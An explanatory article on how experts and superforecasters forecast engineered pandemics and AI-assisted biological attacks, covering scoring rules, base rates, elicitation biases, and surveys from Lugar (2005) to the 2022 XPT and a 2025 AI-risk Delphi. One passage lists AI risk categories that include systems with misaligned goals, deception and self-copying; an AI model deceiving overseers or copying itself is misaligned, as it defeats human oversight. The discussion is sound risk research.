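# Expert and Superforecaster Forecasts of Engineered Pandemics and AI-Enabled Biological Risk

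## How rare biological disasters are forecast and scored

An engineered pandemic is a worldwide outbreak that starts from a pathogen people have altered or built. No case has been confirmed, so any estimate of its probability rests largely on judgement. Since 2005, researchers have collected such judgements from specialists in biosecurity and virology, generalists with strong records in forecasting contests, and online crowds. More recently, they have also asked how much artificial intelligence raises the risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) reports that some experts think future AI systems could make attacks more likely by letting more terrorists create biological weapons, while others consider the discussion speculative.

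Forecasts differ in what they count as a disaster. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers the biological questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in 2022. One question was about laboratory escapes that kill at least 1,000 people, and another was about a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. The tournament defined "catastrophe" as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as a world population below 5,000. A 1% probability of such a laboratory escape means something very different from a 1% probability of extinction, so a forecast is of little use without its threshold.

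### Probabilities and scores

A forecaster answers such a question with a probability between 0 and 100%. The question has a deadline and written criteria, and it resolves when someone can use the criteria to settle the answer. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) cites Mill and Keynes among those who doubted that a one-off event can have a probability. It also gives the reply that every event is unique in some way, so its probability depends on which events one groups it with.

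Forecasting researchers mostly avoid this problem by treating each probability as a person's degree of belief and checking many such probabilities together. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives the example of a general who claims a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses it. He may have judged badly or been unlucky. But across all the battles where generals claimed a 70% chance, they should have won about 70%. Researchers call this match between stated probability and observed frequency calibration.

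Calibration isn't enough, since a person who quotes the long-run average every time is well calibrated and not much help. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

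Researchers average this score over many questions. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. In Friedman's study of nearly 2,000 national security officials, the average participant scored 0.280, and 68% would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

The Brier score works poorly for rare events. Suppose two people forecast the chance of a major epidemic next year, one at 0.3% and the other at 1.5%. If there is no epidemic, they score 0.000009 and 0.000225, a difference that becomes negligible when averaged with scores on a few ordinary questions about elections. If there is an epidemic, they score 0.994 and 0.970, which are both very poor and nearly the same, even though the second person gave it five times the probability. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Brier scores put too much weight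 on questions with high base rates.

The logarithmic score does better here. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the two forecasters would get −5.8 and −4.2 for the epidemic, and anyone who had said 0% would get minus infinity. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it for people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters can expect to score best by reporting what they believe.

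### From many forecasters to one number

Most studies report a group's median forecast, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the interquartile range, which runs from the answer a quarter of the way up the sorted list to the answer three quarters of the way up. If five people put the risk at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2% and 20%, the median is 0.5% and the interquartile range is 0.3% to 2%. The mean is 4.6%, mostly because of the 20% forecast.

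Researchers like the median because a single extreme answer has little effect on it, but it ignores how far the other forecasts are from the middle. If each of the five is equally likely to be right, the group's probability is the mean, 4.6%, and a government estimating expected deaths would want that figure. When probabilities are tiny, the median and mean can differ by a factor of ten, so the choice between them may affect the result more than the participants' discussion does.

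The interquartile range shows how much people disagree, but not how unsure each person is, and the truth may lie outside it. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has run many expert elicitations, prefers not to combine judgements at all. In his slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he argues for showing the range of judgements because, when experts hold very different models of the science, the combined answer may represent nobody's view.

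### Superforecasters and domain experts

The word "superforecaster" comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. According to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), the questions stayed open for weeks or months, and the data cover 498 of them. The organisers identified the most accurate participants and developed them as a group. Williams explains that for the XPT, FRI counted as superforecasters people who had earned the label in a 2015 study of that tournament, plus top performers in later short-run contests by the company Good Judgment Inc. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) quotes the 2015 study's finding that typical forecasters tended to answer in multiples of 10%, while superforecasters were the most likely to use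 steps of 1%. That habit is relevant to forecasting rare events.

A domain expert is someone whom researchers recruit for subject knowledge, here mostly biosecurity, virology or laboratory biology, and who usually has no scored forecasts. Superforecasters have a scored record, but in other subjects and over short periods (up to two years, according to a reader's comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*). Whether that record or subject knowledge matters more for forecasts decades ahead is an open question.

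### Base rates

Forecasters commonly start from a base rate, the frequency of the event in some stretch of the past, and then adjust for what has changed. The difficulty is choosing a reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable. XPT teams estimated how often natural pathogens had killed more than 1% of humanity in a five-year period. Williams reports that their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 0.5% a year and were most often 0.3% to 0.35%. The estimates depended on which centuries and epidemics the teams included, and several doubted the death tolls from the distant past.

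An annual rate becomes a probability by 2100 in the following way. At 0.3% a year, the chance of a quiet year is 0.997. The chance of 77 quiet years in a row, which takes us from 2023 to the end of the century, is 0.997^77, or about 0.79. What remains is the chance of at least one event:

1 − 0.997^77 ≈ 0.21, or about 21%.

Multiplying 77 years by 0.3% a year gives 23%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts futures with more than one event. With that corrected, a rate of 0.35% a year gives 24%, which accounts for the 20–24% that several XPT teams derived from their base rates. The teams' lowest and highest annual rates, 0.1% and 0.5%, give 7% and 32%. A forecast of 3% by 2100 corresponds to about 0.04% a year. Most XPT forecasters ended below the historical rate, citing vaccines, antibiotics and better disease surveillance.

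Forecasters have much less history to draw on for human-caused disasters. XPT forecasters disagreed over whether to count only confirmed uses of biological weapons, or also attempts, suspected uses, and cases where a group would have used such a weapon if it could have obtained one. They also disagreed over whether to count suspected laboratory escapes and near misses. Most counted only events that would have satisfied the question, which gave them a base rate of zero for most of the questions on biological weapons. The exception was the question about use by states causing at least 1,000 deaths, for which they could cite Japan's attacks on China in the Second World War.

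The absence of an event since 1945 is compatible with a wide range of annual risks, including some that most people would find alarming. If the true risk were 1% a year, there would still be about a 45% chance of seeing no event in 80 years. At 0.3% a year, the chance would be 79%. These calculations assume the same risk every year, which is a reasonable simplification for natural plagues but doubtful where the technology keeps changing.

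### Why the headline forecasts cannot soon be scored

Assume there is no prior reason to prefer either of the two forecasters at 0.3% and 1.5% a year. Each year without an epidemic slightly favours the lower forecast, which gave that outcome a probability of 0.997 against 0.985. After *n* quiet years, the odds of the higher forecast relative to the lower are (0.985/0.997)^*n*. After ten years that is 0.89, which shouldn't change anyone's view much. The record favours the lower forecast by ten to one only after about 190 years, since (0.985/0.997)^190 ≈ 0.1.

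An actual epidemic would favour the 1.5% forecaster by five to one, enough to offset the evidence from roughly 133 quiet years. The log score, added up year by year, tracks exactly this evidence. While no epidemic occurs, the gap between the two forecasters' scores grows by about 0.012 a year and reaches 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten, in year 190. A better scoring rule can't make up for the shortage of events. Righetti cites the same point from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, which found that checking predictions of rare events against the past yields little signal.

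A long-dated question such as "Will this happen by 2100?" can resolve yes next year, but it can't resolve no until 2100. Paleka and colleagues found this problem in tests of AI forecasters, where at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset were included only because the event had happened early. Scoring only the resolved questions in a set of disaster forecasts would make pessimistic forecasters look more accurate than they are.

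This is why researchers are interested in questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute put many into the XPT, and its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 had resolved by mid-2025, with superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall. Williams suggests others that would bear more directly on biological risk, such as the number of detected spillovers from animals to people, or the share of DNA-synthesis companies that screen their customers and orders. Accurate answers to these would be some evidence of good judgement about pandemics, but how much is a guess, because someone can forecast vaccine sales very accurately and terrorism very badly.

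FRI has also paid bonuses for "intersubjective accuracy", the ability to predict other participants' forecasts, which can be scored without waiting for the questions to resolve. People who understand everyone's reasoning may also be better judges of the question. But the bonuses could equally reward skill at guessing what the group thinks, and no one can tell which skill they reward until the long-term questions resolve.

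### Objections to expert elicitation

Expert elicitation is the formal collection of expert judgements. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, defends the method as an addition to other evidence and lists the ways it goes wrong. His most basic worry is that some topics may have no experts, because people can know a great deal about a subject and still have no basis for predicting it. Morgan thinks this is more likely the further a question moves from natural science towards individual and social behaviour. Forecasting an engineered epidemic involves both kinds of question. A virologist has real grounds for judging whether an altered virus would spread, but much weaker grounds for judging whether anyone will try to release one.

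Overconfidence is the best documented fault in expert judgment. Morgan's slides show that for more than two decades, the error ranges on physicists' recommended values for the speed of light excluded the best modern measurement. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that technology outcomes fall outside experts' stated ranges too often. When Friedman's officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time, and when they claimed complete certainty they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

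Friedman's data give mixed evidence on whether low pandemic forecasts are too low. Statements that officials gave a "remote chance" of being true turned out true 12% of the time, which suggests that people dismiss possibilities too easily. But when he asked half the group a question and the other half its exact opposite, the two average answers summed to 110%, so people also lean towards believing whichever possibility they are asked about. His questions mostly concerned current facts, and many were close calls, so it wouldn't be safe to apply either correction to a 0.1% forecast.

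Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first number considered and adjust too little. The standard remedy is to leave the best guess until last. Morgan illustrates this with a colleague's drive to the airport. He first asks for the longest time the drive could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a drive that took 60, and the maximum goes up to 65. Morgan asks for a best estimate only after similar questions about the minimum and the values in between. These questions also counter availability, the habit of judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind.

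Another remedy is to structure how a group makes its forecasts. In a procedure that Burgman described in a talk published by i2Insights (2026), experts answer test questions to check their calibration, agree on what each question means, make a first estimate, discuss their differences and then give a final estimate. Even a little feedback helps. The average Brier score of Friedman's officials improved from 0.291 to 0.274 after they spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence, although they would still have scored better by answering 50% throughout. Numbers are also less ambiguous than words. When Morgan's colleagues on a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory committee put figures on the word "likely", their minimum probabilities spanned four orders of magnitude.

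Panels are rarely representative, and Morgan doesn't think they should be, because he wants them to include every major school of thought. Readers are mistaken when they treat the median of such a panel as the opinion of a profession. Williams warns against reading the XPT's 14 biorisk experts this way, since FRI recruited partly among people who study existential risk.

The remedies are weakest for very small probabilities. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024) found that people gave some probability to near-impossible outcomes, and suggested that the logarithmic answer scale was partly responsible. A finer scale seems to help skilled forecasters, however. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from numerical precision were especially large for very rare events.

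The format in which people give their answers can greatly change their estimates of very small risks. In a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. After a reader raised this result in a comment on FRI's announcement, an FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, said they expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because experts mostly arrived with settled views and superforecasters are more comfortable with probabilities. The reader replied that a smaller effect could still be three or four orders of magnitude. The employee had already acknowledged that forecasting low probabilities is "very little studied".

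## Expert surveys and Delphi studies, 2005 to 2026

Expert surveys on biological attacks began well before FRI's tournament. In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 people whose opinions on weapons proliferation he respected. He published the 85 replies in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). The respondents included former defence secretaries, diplomats, arms inspectors and scholars. In describing their experience, Lugar listed diplomacy, military affairs and intelligence gathering, but not biology or public health.

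Lugar asked for the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". The median answer was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten, and the means were 19.7% and 32.6%. He did not say how many deaths counted as "numerous", so respondents could reasonably have disagreed about whether to include a repeat of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

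The two medians are consistent, since each works out to about 2% a year, but individual answers varied widely. Of the 79 people who answered the ten-year question, three put the risk below 4% and 32 put it at 40% or more, including four who put it at 97% or more.

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reanalyzed Lugar's charts, which also cover nuclear, chemical and radiological attacks. They estimated that the type of weapon and the length of the time window explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. The rest came from differences among respondents that nobody can now trace, because Lugar didn't collect their reasoning. Booker and colleagues also found that the 50–59% band held 12.3% of the answers, compared with 4.5% in the band below and 3.7% in the band above. Many people had probably written 50%, which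 can mean "I don't know".

### What a quiet decade can show

The ten-year period in Lugar's survey ended in 2015, and none of the attacks he asked about had happened by the time Booker and colleagues wrote in 2024. They call the experts' predictions poor and suggest that good predictors would mostly have given probabilities below 10%.

That judgment is too harsh for the biological question alone. A 20% forecast implies an 80% chance of no attack in the decade. Even at the experts' average of 32.6%, the same analysis gives a 72% chance of no biological attack in ten years (simple subtraction gives 67%), so the panel thought a decade without one was more likely.

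Taking all four weapons together gives a slightly better test. The average ten-year answers were 29% for a nuclear attack, 33% for a biological one, 31% for a chemical one and 40% for a radiological one, so the panel in effect expected 1.3 kinds of attack and saw none. If the four risks were independent, the chance of that would be

0.71 × 0.67 × 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 0.20.

Lugar warned that the risks aren't independent and put the combined ten-year risk at up to 70%, which leaves at least a 30% chance of no attack. Booker and colleagues couldn't work out where he got the 70%. Either way, ten years without an attack was about as surprising as two heads in a row. If the same risks had continued for a second decade, the chance of no attack in twenty years would be 4% to 9%. Twenty years without an attack is therefore stronger evidence that the panel was too pessimistic, although it wasn't asked about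 a second decade.

The decade without an attack is strong evidence only against individual respondents who were nearly certain of one. A 2% forecast gave that outcome a probability of 0.98 and a 20% forecast gave it 0.80, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 to one. The outcome also doesn't show whether a high forecast was wrong or was a warning that helped prevent an attack. Lugar wanted more money for securing weapons and materials, as did 79% of the people he surveyed. If governments did more as a result and it worked, a 20% forecast could have been sensible in 2005.

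Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, published *Predicting Peril or the Peril of Prediction?* in 2011, before the period covered by Lugar's survey had ended. He sorted writers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism into optimists, pessimists and pragmatists. He argued that they disagree in large part because they make different assumptions about what terrorists want and can do, and that with so few attacks on record, experts have little chance to correct ordinary biases. If he is right, one would expect much of the variation in Lugar's survey to be unexplained, as 92% of it was.

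Lugar said he did not intend the survey as a scientific poll. According to Booker and colleagues, most documents that cite it ignore this. A Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory review of those citations (2024) includes a 2005 paper by Pinker that gives Lugar's averages as the probabilities of attacks on the United States, although Lugar's nuclear question was about an explosion anywhere in the world and his biological question named no country.

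### Avian influenza, 2006

Forecasts of natural outbreaks can be checked sooner. At a meeting about pandemic influenza, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 19 medical experts and 17 experts from related non-medical fields about H5N1, a bird flu virus that sometimes infected people but rarely passed between them. The medical experts gave a median probability of about 15% that it would start spreading efficiently from person to person within three years. If it did, they saw almost no chance of adequate vaccines or antiviral drugs.

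H5N1 did not start spreading that way. In 2009, at about the time the window closed, an H1N1 virus from pigs caused a pandemic. The medical experts' 15% looks reasonable for H5N1, but the question covered only one of the viruses that could have caused a pandemic. Their vaccine forecast was conditional on an H5N1 pandemic, so nobody can score it. The H1N1 pandemic provides a rough check, and its vaccine reached most Americans too late for the autumn wave.

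The next pandemic after 2006 was caused by a different virus from the one in this survey. Surveys of biological attacks can miss the next attack in the same way when they name a type of attacker or a weapon.

### Disasters before 2100

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, used a much longer window. They circulated an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, and asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. For pandemics, the median answers were:

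| Deaths in the largest single pandemic | Engineered | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 30% | 60% |
| At least 1 billion | 10% | 5% |
| Human extinction | 2% | 0.05% |

Participants thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but that an engineered pandemic was forty times as likely to cause extinction. The usual argument for this is that natural selection doesn't favour a virus that kills all its hosts, whereas a person might deliberately build one.

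The small difference between the upper rows of the engineered column is harder to defend. The probability falls only from 30% to 10% as the death toll rises a thousandfold, from a million to a billion. Taken literally, one in three engineered pandemics that killed a million people would go on to kill a billion. Participants may have had reasons for thinking so, but people also tend to adjust their estimates too little when only the size of a disaster changes. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference about catastrophes, which probably raised all the figures.

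COVID-19 killed more than a million people in its first year. If it had a natural origin, it resolved the 60% forecast for a natural pandemic only twelve years into a 92-year window. If it came from a laboratory accident, which some US intelligence agencies think is more likely, that forecast remains open. The forecast for an engineered pandemic might also remain open, because a laboratory can leak an unaltered virus.

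### The bioweapons Delphi study, 2015

*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 59 participants came from the life sciences and public health as well as national security, so the panel knew much more biology than Lugar's. Their mean estimated probability that a biological attack would make more than 100 people ill within ten years was 57.5%. Even after participants had seen each other's answers, their final estimates ranged from very unlikely to nearly certain.

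No attack of that size is publicly known to have happened in the next decade. A forecast of 57.5% for an event that didn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. One question is weak evidence about a panel's accuracy, for the same reasons as with Lugar's panel, but the base rate also suggested a lower forecast. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella and made about 750 people ill. If that was the only such attack in the 70 years to 2015, the rate is one in 70 a year, or about 13% in a decade. Undetected attacks, or technology that had become much easier to use, could justify a higher figure, but 57.5% implies that the annual risk had become about six times as large.

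### Estimates by single authors

Some of the most quoted figures come from individual authors. *12 Risks with infinite impact*, a 2015 Global Challenges Foundation report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, gives synthetic biology a 0.01% chance of an "infinite" impact within 100 years, meaning human extinction or a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next century at about 1 in 30. He defines existential catastrophe similarly, as extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.

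The table puts these estimates beside the surveys. The last column spreads each probability evenly over its window.

| Source | Event | Window | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar | Terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 10 years | 20% (median) | 2.2% |
| Boddie and colleagues | Attack that makes over 100 people ill | 10 years | 57.5% (mean) | 8.2% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Engineered pandemic that kills at least 1 million | To 2100 | 30% (median) | 0.4% |
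| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction from an engineered pandemic | To 2100 | 2% (median) | 0.02% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | Extinction or permanent collapse from synthetic biology | 100 years | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | 100 years | 3.3% | 0.03% |

Most of the spread in the last column comes from the severity of the event, and the annual risk mostly falls as severity rises, as expected. But the bottom two rows cover nearly the same outcome over the same length of time, and Ord's figure is more than 300 times Pamlin and Armstrong's. Ord says his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, which is far too little to explain the gap.

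These authors disagreed as much as independent experts might, even though Sandberg, Bostrom, Armstrong and Ord all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The full version of the 2015 report also lists Sandberg and Ord among the people involved. Ord's figure is close to the 2% from the 2008 conference, but agreement between colleagues who draw on the same literature adds little evidence.

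### AI experts on dangerous capabilities and weapons, 2026

The newest study of this kind, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is about AI, and biological weapons are only one part of it. The three-round Delphi study ran from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as work at an AI laboratory or a policy institute, or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Between rounds, they saw charts of the group's ratings and other participants' written reasons.

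The study covers 24 risks, and AI-assisted biological attacks could fall under two of them:

- "Weapons and cyberattacks" means people using AI to develop or use weapons. It includes malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- "Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems having abilities that could cause mass harm, whether through misuse, an accident or the system's own misaligned goals. Weapons development is on this list, as are deception, persuasion, cyber-offence and the ability of a system to copy itself.

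Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories, so adding the two probabilities would count some of the same disasters twice.

For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The catastrophic level started at more than 1 million deaths or at least $100 billion in financial losses. It also included harms that are hard to count, such as a global collapse of democracy. Participants did this for two scenarios covering the next five years. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their current practices and add no new measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The average probabilities of catastrophic harm were:

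| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |

The intervals show only how far the average might move with a different sample of similar experts.

A probability of 21% over five years is about 4.6% a year, roughly twice the annual risk implied by Lugar's median for an attack that needed only "numerous" deaths. The 21% figure is much further above the forecasting tournament estimates cited by Saeri and colleagues, which range from 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, though at a threshold of 800 million deaths.

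#### A much broader event

Much of the difference comes from what counts as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and Japan's earthquake and tsunami in 2011 each did more than $100 billion of damage, but neither killed close to a million people. US regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so a million deaths would be equivalent to about $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion financial threshold. An expert could therefore assign a 20% probability to a catastrophe while expecting expensive cyberattacks and no biological attack.

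The threshold may be even lower in practice, because the scale describes amounts of harm without tying them to a single event. One participant who commented on AI discrimination reasoned in billions of dollars a year, so some participants were probably adding up losses over the period. NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by the usual estimate, and ten attacks of that size in five years would reach the threshold.

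#### A different kind of expert

Participants chose which risks they knew enough about to rate, with 120 claiming expertise in dangerous capabilities and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks. Nobody had to know virology or have studied terrorism. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants have no forecasting record, that volunteers for a survey of AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that asking people only about their own specialty may raise the estimates further. These concerns also apply to biosecurity panels, but a specialist in biological weapons would at least know the history of failed attempts.

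#### The answer format

Participants gave numbers rather than simple ratings, but the five levels could still have influenced those numbers. A person with no opinion who spread the 100 points evenly would give the catastrophic level 20%, almost exactly the panel's average for both risks. Psychologists have found that people lean towards an even spread when given a list of categories, an effect called partition dependence. The panel leaned towards the more severe levels, with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 for both risks, compared with 3 for an even spread. But having 100 points to share out makes 1% feel like a small answer, and someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000 has no convenient way to say so.

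Reporting the mean instead of the median probably also raises the figures, since Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

A rough check suggests that the figures are too high if one reads them literally. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least

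1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they didn't ask about the combined risk and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the categories overlap heavily, the combined risk would be far below 85%. They also describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, which is the right way to read them. The ranking of the risks is more informative than the percentages, but it doesn't separate dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks, which tied on average severity.

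#### What the mitigation figures mean

The fall from 21% to 12% is the panel's guess at what reasonable precautions would achieve. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short to avoid anchoring participants on a particular policy, and they acknowledge that participants may have imagined quite different ones. They also point out that risks with higher initial estimates had more room to fall, so the size of a drop doesn't show how easy the panel thought a risk was to reduce.

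The comparison is even weaker for biological weapons because a single figure covers both weapons and cyberattacks. It doesn't distinguish between safeguards inside AI models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and better defences against malware, and a participant may have been thinking of any or all of these.

The forecasts will be hard to score in 2030, even with close monitoring. Some governments and companies will have added precautions by then and others won't, so neither scenario will match what happened. If a large attack occurs, someone will also have to decide whether AI contributed enough for it to count, and the study has no rule for that.

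## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Before the XPT, Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and FRI's research director, searched the literature for forecasts of humanity's worst risks. He found Ord's personal estimates, some think-tank figures, and a survey that people had filled in quickly at a conference, very probably the Oxford one. He said in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that he knew of no systematic attempt to ask a large group about all these risks together. In 2021 he and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, applied for a grant to do this. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

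FRI published the results in 2023 in a report of about 800 pages. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is a journal-length account focused on why the two groups failed to persuade each other.

### Who took part

FRI recruited the superforecasters with Good Judgment Inc. It looked for experts by advertising, approaching organisations that work on existential risk, and contacting academic departments and research labs. One advertisement, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, appeared on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often conclude that existential risk deserves more attention. Readers could express interest by answering questions about their views on existential risk.

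About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted them by publications and work history, and a third person helped settle disagreements. The organisers wanted experts on each topic roughly in proportion to the number of questions about it, so they selected more experts on AI than on climate change. Fourteen of the experts specialised in biology.

Eight of the 14 experts were graduate students and one was a professor, according to Williams. The others included policy researchers and two medical doctors. Six of the 14 worked in health security, one specialized in synthetic biology and one in bioengineering. The panel probably knew the policy debates about engineered pathogens well, but it's less clear that it could judge how hard such a pathogen would be to make.

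### Four months of forecasting

Karger described four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. They joined teams of their own kind and revised their forecasts. Superforecasters worked with superforecasters, and experts with experts from all the fields.
3. The organisers merged these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to discuss the questions with each other before revising again.
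4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and updated its own if it learned something new.

The organisers asked for written reasons as well as numerical forecasts at every stage. Each team combined its reasons in a wiki, which gave the best argument for the team's median forecast, the case for plausible higher and lower ones, and the main points of disagreement. Participants wrote more than five million words in total.

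Fourteen questions concerned biology. Three were compulsory, and the others ranged from bioweapon attacks and laboratory escapes to malaria deaths and the uptake of new mRNA vaccines. Karger's team spent about six months on definitions because some questions, such as the one about laboratory escapes, would be hard to settle. People may never agree on whether an outbreak began in a laboratory, as with COVID-19, so the organisers planned to ask a panel for the probability of a laboratory origin and count a 30% chance as 0.3 of an event. Forecasts for this question are therefore expected numbers of events and can be fractions.

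FRI held money back to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate answers to the shorter-run questions. Feedback on the long-run questions comes too slowly for this, a problem that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had raised a few months earlier. For those questions, FRI paid for intersubjective accuracy instead. Participants first gave their own view without payment, and were then paid for how closely they predicted the answers of the superforecasters and the experts. The headline figures are mostly the unpaid answers.

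Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an experiment that supports this kind of payment. His team put short-run questions to 1,500 members of the public in three equal groups. It rewarded one group for accuracy and another for predicting superforecasters' answers, and gave the third neither incentive. The two groups with incentives were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. So people seem to forecast better when they have a reason to guess what a skilled group thinks. But the skilled group may itself be wrong about extinction, which the experiment didn't test.

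Participants could also earn money by being persuasive. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

### Why nobody debated the worst cases

FRI left the most severe biological questions out of this process because of "information hazards", meaning harm from the spread of true information. It worried that people might come up with dangerous ideas while discussing and writing up how a pathogen could kill billions. It asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens only in surveys before and after the tournament, with no written reasons. The debate still covered engineered pathogens that kill more than 1% of humanity, bioweapon attacks and laboratory escapes.

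The precaution seems sensible, because arguing persuasively that a pathogen could kill everybody requires saying something about how. But it left no record of anyone's reasoning about extinction from an engineered pathogen, the question on which the two groups disagreed most.

### Forecasts to 2100

The table gives the median forecasts that Williams reports. The figures for deaths of more than 1% of humanity come from the last stage of the tournament, after debate, and the rest come from the final survey.

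| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% within five years | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 1% | 0.85% |
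| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

"Natural" here means not genetically engineered, so an unaltered virus that escaped from a laboratory or was used as a weapon would presumably fall in the lower half of the table.

The experts' 1% for extinction is below the Oxford conference's 2% and Ord's 3.3% for existential catastrophe. The superforecasters' 0.01% matches Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for synthetic biology. The two groups' forecasts therefore span almost the whole range of earlier estimates.

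The gap between the groups grows with the severity of the event. They differ by a factor of 2.6 on whether an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. For at least 10% of humanity the factor is nearly four, and for extinction it is a hundred. Dividing each median by the one above it gives a rough idea of how each group thinks such a disaster would develop:

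- **Superforecasters:** one in five engineered pathogens that kill 1% of humanity goes on to kill 10% (0.8 ÷ 4), and one in eighty of those causes extinction (0.01 ÷ 0.8).
- **Biorisk experts:** about three in ten go from 1% to 10% (3 ÷ 10.25), and one in three of those causes extinction (1 ÷ 3).

These ratios are approximate, because a ratio of two medians needn't match any one person's view and the 1% question came from a different stage. Still, most of the disagreement seems to be about whether a pandemic that had killed 800 million people would go on to leave fewer than 5,000 alive. A pathogen would have to reach nearly every remote island and isolated community to do that, which the superforecasters evidently thought very unlikely. The experts may have had in mind a pathogen designed to do this, or several released together, but without written reasons this is a guess.

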